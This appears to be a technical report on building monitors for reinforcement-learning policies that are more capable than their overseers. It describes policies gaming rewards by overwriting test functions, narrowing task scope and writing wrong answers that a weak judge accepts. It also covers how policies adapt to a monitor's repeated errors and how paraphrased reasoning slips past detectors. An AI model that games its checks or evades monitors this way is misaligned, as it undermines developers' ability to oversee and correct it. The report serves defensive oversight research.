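# Bootstrapping monitors for models that start out more capable than their overseers

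## Why an overseer can start behind the model it oversees

In AI safety, a monitor is a model that reads the outputs of another model, called the policy, and scores or flags them for bad behaviour. A monitor is one kind of overseer, a term for any person, model or combination of them that judges a policy's outputs. Developers use monitors because people cannot read everything a policy writes and cannot always check what they do read. But the policy is often a strong model before anyone has prepared a monitor for it, so the monitor must either catch up or judge a model more capable than itself. Bootstrapping a monitor means building it up from this weaker starting point with whatever models and labels are available.

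Suppose a developer has a pretrained coding model, which learned to write code by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train it to solve harder problems. The model writes many attempted solutions, a program runs tests on each, and attempts that pass earn a reward. An update to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) then makes rewarded attempts more likely. Tests can have loopholes, and a model that finds one earns the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. So the developer adds a monitor to read each attempt and take the reward away from those that cheat, but the only model available for this is a general-purpose language model that has never judged code.

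*Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, comes close to this case. It trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on problems from the programming site Leetcode. A flaw in the set-up let a solution overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time on evaluation problems. One of the monitors was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, which was given a prompt but no training for the task. It identified hacks with 67% accuracy on held-out examples, but with only about 50% accuracy on the attempts that Qwen3-4B produced during training. A monitor with access to the true test results kept hacking near zero when the penalty for a flagged attempt equalled the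 reward for a correct solution.

Haiku 4.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B on almost any general test. It had not been trained for this task, though the team also attributed its weak performance to a tight budget and expected a more expensive judge to do better. An overseer can be well ahead of the policy in one respect and behind in another, and a developer has to know where it is behind before choosing a remedy.

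### Untrained, smaller or less informed

An overseer may lag in training, in size or in information.

A *training gap* exists when the overseer is able to judge but has had too little practice. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45% of reward hacks when it saw each coding session alone and 63% when it could compare sessions side by side. The weights were the same both times, so part of the shortfall came from how the researchers posed the task. Training on labelled examples addresses the gap more directly. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained a detector on annotated coding sessions from one small model, Qwen3-8B. When they used it to penalise cheating, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the policy changed. Training does not always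 transfer so well. In *RH-Detect* (2026), fine-tuning raised the monitor's average performance across unseen data sources but lowered it on one of them.

A *size gap* exists when the overseer is the less capable model, usually because it has fewer parameters or had less pretraining. Developers often accept this gap deliberately, since a small monitor takes little compute to run on every output and a weaker model may be easier to trust. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) asked monitors to tell cheating from honest failure in 60 runs of an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. With one prompt, a monitor built on the same 8B model caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, caught 9 attempts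 and flagged one honest failure when given the same inputs as the 8B monitor under the second prompt. Fourteen attempts is a small sample, and the two models differ in more than capability. Still, rewording the 8B monitor's prompt mostly traded one kind of error for the other, as one would expect of a monitor near its limit. Possible remedies are a larger model, more computation for each judgement, or help from a second strong model that argues against the model being overseen. Labelled examples may also help, within the limits of the small model's capacity.

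An *information gap* exists when the policy has access to something the overseer cannot see. In Kezendirane's environment, for example, the agent had to reconcile a set of orders with delivery records. It chose which orders were in scope, and its visible score was the fraction of those it had marked complete. In one scripted run, the agent reconciled three of six orders, dropped the other three from the scope and scored 100%. Its final report was literally true, so a monitor that reads only the report has almost no evidence of the omission. More training or more parameters cannot recover a fact that is absent from the input.

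The obvious remedy for an information gap is to show the monitor more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read a policy's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, with monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting. It can also make up for other gaps. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o only a prompt and the reasoning of a frontier model in training, and found it very effective at catching reward hacks. But more evidence can hurt a monitor that cannot use it, so a developer who closes the information gap may still face a size gap. When Kezendirane added a digest of every state change to the action log, the 8B monitor caught three more cheating attempts, but its false alarms on honest failures rose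 from 10 to 20 out of 35.

### Why oversight rarely begins with training

All three gaps would matter less if the overseer could develop alongside the policy from the first training step, but the Alignment Forum post *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* argues that it cannot. The post is about inner misalignment, in which a model trained on the right objective learns a different one. It uses "oversight" to mean a check with access to the model's internals, whose result feeds back into training as an extra penalty. Such a check should start early because a model that has become deceptive may hide its reasoning from the overseer. The penalty therefore ought to steer training away from deceptive models before it reaches one.

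The argument faces two obstacles. First, a model near initialisation is "a random soup of tensors", with no coherent features for interpretability tools to find and no behaviour for trick inputs to expose. Second, people cannot understand a large model unaided, so another model has to help them. Many proposals use an amplified version of the policy itself, perhaps as an extra output attached to the same network, but at the start of training that helper is no more capable than the policy. It must first learn to use language coherently and learn roughly what people find acceptable, both through pretraining, and then be trained further to be a useful overseer. Some pretraining must therefore happen without oversight, and developers have to make sure that it does not produce a capable, misaligned model.

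A reply in the comments disputes the part about the helper, arguing that the overseer need not be as new as the policy, because a previous or smaller model can get the new overseer started or cross-check it. The commenter adds that capabilities grow smoothly with scale, so a smaller model is a fair guide to a larger, less-trained one. This seems right about competence, and it means the overseer doesn't have to start from noise. It doesn't show that the earlier model can be trusted, and the commenter concedes that trust is hard to ground. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, another forum post, puts the objection more sharply: if a system is safe because its assistant was safe, the argument still needs a first safe assistant. It also remains true that a random network offers nothing to inspect, but this matters little while the network can do nothing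 coherent. The risk lies between the network's first coherent behaviour and the first competent check.

In current practice that stretch can include all of pretraining. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes checking training environments for loopholes before reinforcement learning, monitoring episodes during it, and using the same tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. These checks all apply after pretraining. Anthropic considers misbehaviour that originates in pretraining harder to detect during training, and believes it is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents. This gives some support to the concern raised in the forum post. Anthropic expects such behaviour to be patchy rather than strategic at current capability levels, which would make it less dangerous than the deception described in the post, but monitoring alone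 cannot confirm that judgement.

Using an older or smaller overseer also builds in a size gap, which may not show at first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set up this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge that supplied its reward was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out mathematics problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it. In runs where the judge worked alone, reward then kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

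### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on how to improve an overseer that is behind the model it oversees comes from related problems in which one model learns from another's judgments. Three of these problems recur throughout this report, and each differs from monitoring in an important way.

The first is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples such as images. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample $x$ came from real data rather than from $G$. The two play a game over a single quantity:

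$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator raises a shared objective by telling real samples from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by producing samples that pass as real. With the generator as policy and the discriminator as overseer, this is a well-studied case of two models that must keep pace. But the training program can automatically label each sample by whether it came from the data or the generator, so the discriminator never runs out of correct labels. Labels for bad behaviour take more work. Jiang and colleagues needed 173,561 annotated coding sessions, and Kezendirane had to replay every episode and undo each manipulation to see whether it had inflated the score. The desired end point also differs. For a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$,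 the best discriminator is $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, which equals one half everywhere once the generator matches the data. That is success for a GAN, but a monitor that can only guess while its policy still cheats has failed.

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning pair the policy (the actor) with a value critic, a model that predicts the reward a partly finished output will earn. The critic often starts untrained beside a competent policy, which makes it the nearest relative of a monitor with a training gap. In many of these methods the prediction serves only as a baseline, so that an attempt counts as good if it earns more than the critic expected. The policy's parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

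$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward actually earned and $b(s)$ is the critic's prediction. The probabilities of all actions sum to one whatever $\theta$ is, so $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, and the baseline drops out on average. As Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, point out, even a bad baseline leaves the direction unbiased. A poor value critic adds noise and slows learning, while the true reward still arrives from elsewhere.

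That protection disappears in methods that update the policy directly on the critic's estimates. Pfau and Vinyals warn that in these methods, a wrong critic can produce a policy that never explores enough to correct the critic. A monitor whose flags change the reward is in a similar position, because its mistakes become part of what the policy learns. *Steering RL Training* corrupted a perfect monitor until it was right only 70% of the time, and the resulting penalties damaged the policy's coding ability. After deployment, there may be no reward signal to back up the monitor, so whatever it misses goes through.

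Debate, the third source, assumes from the outset that the judge is weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two equally capable models answer a question and take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. Debate there made up for information the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of gap between judge and debaters across nine tasks. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, but brought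 little or no advantage when the judge was merely the weaker model. Results for human judges also do not carry over to model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but had mixed results with weaker models as judges.

Unlike a typical monitor, a debate judge also has a definite question, rival answers, and an opponent with a strong incentive to point out flaws. A monitor working alone has to notice the flaw itself and recognise it as one. Kezendirane tested Gemini on a form of cheating that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent completed extra, irrelevant orders to raise its completion rate. Gemini usually described the action correctly but flagged none of 30 such episodes, even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on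 the score.

### The order of decisions

The developer with the coding model has to measure the gap first, because a monitor that lacks the action log needs different help from one that lacks practice. The measurement informs the choice of starting weights, which limits what later training can achieve. The developer then pretrains the monitor while the policy is fixed, so that the policy's outputs don't change while they are being labelled. Next comes a warm-up on the policy's own outputs, before the monitor's verdicts are used to train the policy. Once that training starts, the policy changes, and the developer must keep updating the monitor to match or find support for one that stays weaker. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the judgements of a stronger or slower overseer, comes last because it needs an overseer whose judgements are good enough to copy.

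## Measuring the gap before and during training

To evaluate a monitor, a developer samples outputs from the policy, labels each one good or bad using a slower, more reliable method, and compares the labels with the monitor's verdicts. The labels might come from hidden tests, replaying an episode, or a careful human reader. Developers commonly use four measures for this comparison, and a useless monitor can do well on any one of them.

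### Four measures and what they miss

Accuracy, the share of outputs that a monitor classifies correctly, means little when most outputs belong to one class. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) asked Qwen3 235B, a large open model, to spot medical answers that agreed with a patient's wrong guess at the diagnosis. It classified 65% of the answers correctly but caught only 14% of the bad ones. Those figures imply that about 61% of the answers were good, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been almost as accurate.

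Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Most monitors score each output, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging it. Developers can compare monitors' recall by setting each threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 5% of good outputs.

What neither rate captures is how many alarms are right, because that depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and the monitor has 70% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 70 of the 100 bad outputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one alarm in eight is right. (Its accuracy is 94.75%, against 99% for never flagging anything.) With a base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are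 right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

At the 0.09% starting rate of cheating in *Steering RL Training*, only one in 80 of this monitor's alarms would be correct. If the policy learned to cheat half the time, 93% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Wong and colleagues set one monitor's threshold to give 5% false positives on its own validation data, but it gave 9.6% on outputs from their coding environment. Another of their judges' scores were so coarse that its strictest usable threshold still flagged 11.1% of good outputs.

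A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of bad outputs, so that 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are bad. Calibration matters when a developer uses the score as a probability, for instance to scale a penalty. Judges are often poorly calibrated. To keep false positives near 5% on the coding task, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.1 for one judge and 0.4 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even a calibrated monitor may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones. In the example above, a monitor that scored every output at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated.

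The fourth measure, explained variance, comes from value critics, and it is a common check on whether a newly pretrained critic is ready for use. If $R$ is the reward an output earns and $V$ is the critic's prediction, then

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, a constant prediction scores 0, and a critic that adds more error than it removes scores below 0. For the 10,000 outputs, with $R = 1$ for a bad output and $V = 1$ for an alarm, the formula gives about −4.1, because false alarms account for most of the error. Replacing each verdict with the true frequency of bad outputs among those given that verdict (12.4% for an alarm, 0.3% for no alarm) raises the score to 0.08. The monitor separates good outputs from bad exactly as well as before, so most of the change comes from calibration.

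Explained variance also has two weaknesses. Adding 5 to every prediction leaves it unchanged, because variance ignores a constant offset. A critic can also score well just by recognising hard problems. Suppose a policy solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that reads the problem but not the attempt can then reach an explained variance of 0.64. Such a critic is good enough for a baseline in reinforcement learning, but it could not do a monitor's job of picking out one bad attempt among several at the same problem.

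### Is judging easier than producing?

A monitor less capable than its policy is worth building only if judging an output can take less ability than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinction between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let $y$ be a model's single answer to a problem $x$, $y^*$ the correct answer, and $f$ a verifier that picks one of $n$ sampled answers. The gap is positive when

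$$\Pr\big[f(x, \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}) = y^*\big] > \Pr[y = y^*]$$

If a model solves every problem 40% of the time, picking at random between two independent attempts gives 40% accuracy, while letting a perfect verifier pick gives 64%. The definition is broad enough to let $f$ be a majority vote, which requires no ability to spot an error. It also covers a model choosing among its own answers, whereas a monitor judges another model's. Contests between an overseer and a separate policy, scored with Elo ratings as in chess, are closer to what a monitor does.

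Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned five language models of differing capability to summarise a passage in answer to a question, say whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw. They measured all three abilities by summary quality. For production, this was the average quality of a single summary. To measure judgement, they had the model write two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. To measure criticism, they had the model critique both summaries and kept the one whose critique people considered less severe. Both summaries answer the same question, so a model gains nothing by recognising hard questions.

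Using a model's judgements or critiques to choose among several samples gave better results than taking a single sample, wherever the models could do the task at all. Judging worked better than critiquing on the summaries and a set of logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On the summaries, the advantage of judging did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not put into their critiques, though they noted that a model acting as judge might instead be recognising the writing style of a careless labeller. If the first explanation is right, a monitor's score may be sound even when its written explanation gives a human reviewer nothing to check. These were 2022 models trained without reinforcement learning, and the paper warned that evaluation is not easier than generation on every task.

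More recent results on mathematics are encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models each checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult problems. On all but a few problems, each model classified steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones, as judged by human annotators. However, this comparison somewhat favors verifiers. A model that accepted every step would score the same at verifying as at solving, and one that rejected every step would score higher at verifying whenever most of its steps were wrong.

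In other cases, the gap narrows or reverses. *The Future of Facts* discusses an earlier evaluation that found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It attributes the result to facts that training had covered well, and a model that already recalls a fact reliably has little to gain from checking it. The paper also cites work in which repeated self-improvement brings the two abilities closer together, so a gap that exists before training may close during it.

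*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which models wrote software checks better than they could classify which checks were correct. The paper itself argues that judging an answer against a given standard is easy, but writing down everything that should count as acceptable is a task of production. A developer who tells a monitor to look for overwritten tests supplies the standard, but a monitor told to look for anything suspicious has to produce its own. That may be why Gemini missed all 30 episodes of the unmentioned form of cheating in Kezendirane's experiment.

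A measured gap therefore applies only to the task and pair of models used to measure it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) separately varies problem difficulty, the answering model's ability and the verifier's ability, across 15 models. A developer should do the same on a small scale, because testing a monitor only on easy problems, or only on a weaker policy's mistakes, leaves out the errors that matter.

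### How much the written reasoning helps

GPT-4o's success in monitoring a frontier model relied on written reasoning, as did the much smaller detector in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which has only 14 million parameters. The detector cost about a ten-thousandth as much per run as a frontier language model used as a judge and matched its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing). A version trained on actions alone reached an AUC of only 0.76. Changing a single token could fool the detector, and paraphrasing the reasoning let 23% of cheating runs through.

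Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, kept the monitor fixed to isolate the effect of the reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 3,632 runs in which AI agents had cheated on computing tasks and 2,352 honest ones. Removing the agents' commentary lowered its AUC only from 0.97 to 0.92, but its recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 44%. If 1% of runs were bad, the share of alarms that were correct would drop from one in seven to one in twelve. AUC can hide a loss of this size because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three models it monitored, so the experiment shows the value of the information but not how well a weaker monitor could use it. The agents' commentary may also have been unusually frank, because a prompt had told them to look for exploits.

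A small monitor can also do worse when it sees the reasoning. *RH-Detect* removed the reasoning from the same transcripts for two judges. The AUC of the larger judge, Qwen Flash, fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but that of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849. When the small judge read only the reasoning, its AUC was 0.655. Kezendirane's 8B monitor had similar trouble with extra evidence. A developer should therefore test the monitor with and without the reasoning before supplying it.

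The benefit also depends on what the policy writes. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on rewards that contradicted their instructions, such as a reward for exceeding a stated word limit. By the end of training, the models broke the instruction in 87% of outputs on average. A monitor that read the instruction and the reasoning, but not the final output, flagged 18% of the violations, because the reasoning still mostly discussed how to comply. A more capable monitor raised the two summary scores by only 0.09 and 0.12. After Yan and Hewitt retrained the models to state in their reasoning what the reward favoured, the original monitor caught 85%. Withholding the output makes this a harsh test, since a simple word count would have caught the overlong answers.

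Yan and Hewitt used a variant of g-mean² as one of their scores. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines g-mean² as recall multiplied by the share of good outputs that the monitor does not flag. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.665, and one that never flags scores 0. The score is useful for tracking a policy over training, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the policy, independent of the monitor's capability. The opposite results for the two judges in *RH-Detect* count against that view.

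Access to readable reasoning is also becoming less dependable. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable through its chain of thought than earlier models. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. A monitor that relies on the reasoning needs to be retested with each new policy.

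### Accuracy before training and performance during it

All the tests described so far measure a monitor on a fixed set of outputs. Wong and colleagues examined whether such tests predict how well a monitor works once its verdicts are used to train the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, in three environments, each with a loophole. The coding environment builds on the one in *Steering RL Training* and keeps its loophole. In the medical environment, half of the patients' leading questions suggest a wrong diagnosis, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns half the reward of a correct answer. The third environment rewards short biographies for accuracy, quality and detail, but counts detail twice, so the policy learns to invent facts. They ran each set-up with ten random seeds for 400 training steps (200 for the biographies), with 256 outputs per step.

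Some of the monitors were language models acting as judges. Others were probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. In the basic coding set-up, a flagged output lost as much reward as a correct solution earned. Most runs ended in hacking anyway, with either type of monitor. The judges had these results on a fixed set of coding outputs before training:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
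|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% |

Wong and colleagues describe the four judges as similar, although Kimi K2.5 has a clear lead. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 offer the cleanest comparison because they scored almost the same on this test, even though GLM 5.1 is the more capable model. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of held-out problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking. This pattern comes from only four judges, and Wong and colleagues call for tests of more. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1, so extra computation is not a reliable substitute for a better model.

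For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

Some of this follows from the incentives. Let a successful hack earn $H$, an honest attempt earn $E$ on average, and a flag cost $P$. Honest work then pays better than hacking when

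$$P\,(r - f) > H - E$$

In the coding environment, a hack received a reward of 3.5, and a flag subtracted 3. An honest attempt averaged about 1.55, since the policy solved roughly 35% of problems when hacking took off. For honest attempts to be rewarded more than hacks, the monitor's recall had to exceed its false-positive rate by more than 0.65. The difference was 0.8 for the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, but only about 0.64 for Qwen3 235B and 0.63 for GLM 5.1. Under both of these judges, hacking therefore had a slightly higher expected reward even before the policy adapted to them. Recall was too low, although the accuracy of 86% looked adequate.

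Incentives cannot explain why the difference is only 0.4 for the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy. That monitor did better because its errors had no pattern, whereas a real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, and the policy adapted to them. On the first three seeds of the runs judged by Qwen3 235B, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges, which were not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. A second judge is therefore a poor independent check if it shares the first one's weaknesses. In the biography environment, a probe caught 68% of hacks before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

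The team then tried lower thresholds, easier training problems and a more capable judge together. In the medical environment, hacking in the judge's runs fell to the rate seen when training without the loophole. In the biography environment, where the basic judge had made no difference, the improved set-up cut hacking by 86 percentage points. The lower thresholds would produce too many false alarms for human reviewers. The best medical probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of good answers. It worked because the team used it to drop outputs from training, where a false alarm wastes a sample but no reviewer's time. The evidence comes from one small policy and known loopholes, and no intervention fully stopped hacking without reducing performance.

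### What to log and when to stop

The most useful record is a regular audit, in which the developer takes a fresh random sample of on-policy outputs, including ones the monitor passed, and labels them by the slow method. The monitor's misses are all among the outputs it didn't flag, and finding them takes many labels. In the base-rate example, about one unflagged output in 315 is bad, so finding ten bad ones means labelling more than 3,000. If a sample of 300 unflagged outputs contains no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad outputs among them is below about 1%.

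The labels also have to cover attempted hacks. Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every successful hack from training, but models still learned to hack in four of ten runs. Their definition of a successful hack excluded solutions that overwrote the tests but then failed them, and solutions that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem legitimately.

Each audit measures the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, along with the policy's true performance, which the developer can plot against the reward the policy earned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy gap, $r^* - \tilde r$, as the true objective minus the reward used in training. The developer can average this gap over the audited sample to see whether the two are diverging.

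The share of outputs that the monitor flags is easy to log but hard to interpret without an audit. In one coding run, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of outputs at the start and almost none by step 400. The policy had never cheated, so every flag was a false positive. The rate fell because the policy adapted to the monitor, but without an audit the drop could be mistaken for a policy giving up cheating.

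If the monitor reads a chain of thought, the log should also cover the reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend a legibility score from 0 to 4, tests of whether the text reflects the model's real reasoning, and the share of harmful behaviour that escapes detection. They also recommend recording how well the monitor does when it sees only actions, only reasoning, and both. The legibility score is not enough on its own because, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out, reasoning can be easy to follow without being faithful.

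Four readings justify halting the policy's training:

- Recall minus the false-positive rate, at the low end of its margin of error, no longer makes honest work pay better than hacking.
- Reward keeps rising while true performance falls, as happened in the debate experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues when the judge worked alone.
- Audits find more bad outputs while the monitor's alarms stay level or decline.
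- The policy's rate of correct answers drops below half its starting level, the point at which Wong and colleagues counted a run as degenerate.

If legibility or the benefit from reading the model's reasoning drops suddenly, the developer should pause training and retest the monitor. A rise in false alarms alone usually requires only a new threshold, and if a value critic's explained variance turns negative, the developer can replace the critic with a constant baseline. After a halt, the developer should keep the outputs that the monitor missed, because they are labelled examples of what it cannot yet detect.

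## Choosing the monitor's size and starting weights

A monitor can learn from the outputs it missed only if its underlying model can represent what was wrong with them, so the developer has to choose that model before training. If the policy is an eight-billion-parameter coding model, the developer can copy it and retrain the copy as a judge, attach a small classifier to the policy's internal activations, or use a separate model that is smaller, larger or about the same size. None of these options gives the monitor practice at monitoring, so a training gap always remains, but some need fewer labelled examples to close it.

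### The options and their costs

To make a monitor from a copy of the policy, the developer adds a scoring head, which turns the model's internal state into a single number, and trains the network on labelled outputs. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) added only two parameters for this. A language model's last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They set aside one token and used the two parameters to shift and scale its logit, which then predicted whether a solution was correct. The other logits still predicted text, and training on both tasks worked better than training on correctness alone.

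A monitor copied from the policy starts with the same size and knowledge as the policy. But judging an output takes a full pass through a model that large, and training it takes much more memory than running it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, put the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state at roughly 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 128 GB for an eight-billion-parameter monitor.

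Adapters avoid most of that training memory. The developer freezes the copied weights and trains small additions to them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common design, a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to train, under 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the monitor begins as an exact copy of the policy. Running it still costs as much as running a full copy. Policy and monitor can share one stored set of weights, but only while the policy's own weights stay fixed.

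A probe, which reads the policy's activations, needs far less compute than a separate monitor model. The policy already computes these activations as it writes, so a linear probe on 4,096 of them adds about 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a monitor of the policy's size. Activations can also carry information that never appears in the text, so a probe may narrow an information gap, but it cannot recover a fact the policy never had.

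In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes matched or beat language-model monitors of around one billion parameters with orders of magnitude less computation. Running a probe on every case and sending only the 40% where it was least certain to a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter monitor worked as well as having that monitor read everything. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes outscored much larger language models at spotting harmful requests, but only the probes had been trained for the task, so the result is little evidence of which would do better after equal training.

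A probe takes little extra compute only if it reads the activations of the model that wrote the output. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also tested probes on text from other models, which meant replaying the text through the 32-billion-parameter model that the probes were built for. Each replay took another full pass, so most of the compute saving disappeared. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists monitor staleness as a separate problem. The policy changes at every step of reinforcement learning, so a probe fitted to its original activations gradually becomes less reliable. This may partly explain why the biography probe tested by Wong and colleagues missed so many of the hacks that emerged during training.

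A separate model of the same size as the policy costs as much to run as a copy of the policy, but it might not make the same mistakes. A smaller trusted model, one the developer believes is too weak or too thoroughly tested to deceive anyone, costs a fraction as much but is still smaller than the policy it monitors. A larger model removes that size gap but costs more per token than the policy, and for a developer's most capable policy, no larger model may exist.

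| Starting point | Cost of judging an output | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with a scoring head | A pass through a model of the policy's size, plus full training memory | Size |
| Copy with adapters | The same pass, with much less training memory | Size |
| Probe on the policy's activations | Almost nothing, unless text must be replayed | Part of the information gap |
| Different model of equal size | About the same as a copy | Size, roughly |
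| Smaller trusted model | A fraction of the policy's cost | None |
| Larger model | More than the policy's cost | Size |

### Does a copy understand its original better?

A copy of the policy might have an advantage beyond its size, because it shares the policy's internal representations and writing habits. Cobbe and colleagues tested this with a generator, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model that wrote solutions, and a verifier that scored them. They started the verifier from either the generator or the pretrained model behind it, and the generator's weights worked slightly better. They suspected that familiarity with the generator's writing style helped the verifier score its solutions. The two starting points differed only by a short period of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how well a verifier started from an unrelated model would work.

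*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained on the same explanations. In one task, the researchers took a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, fed it to an explainer model as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to describe the inputs that activate it. A language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how the researchers translated the activations into its format. Training adapters worked as well as full fine-tuning.

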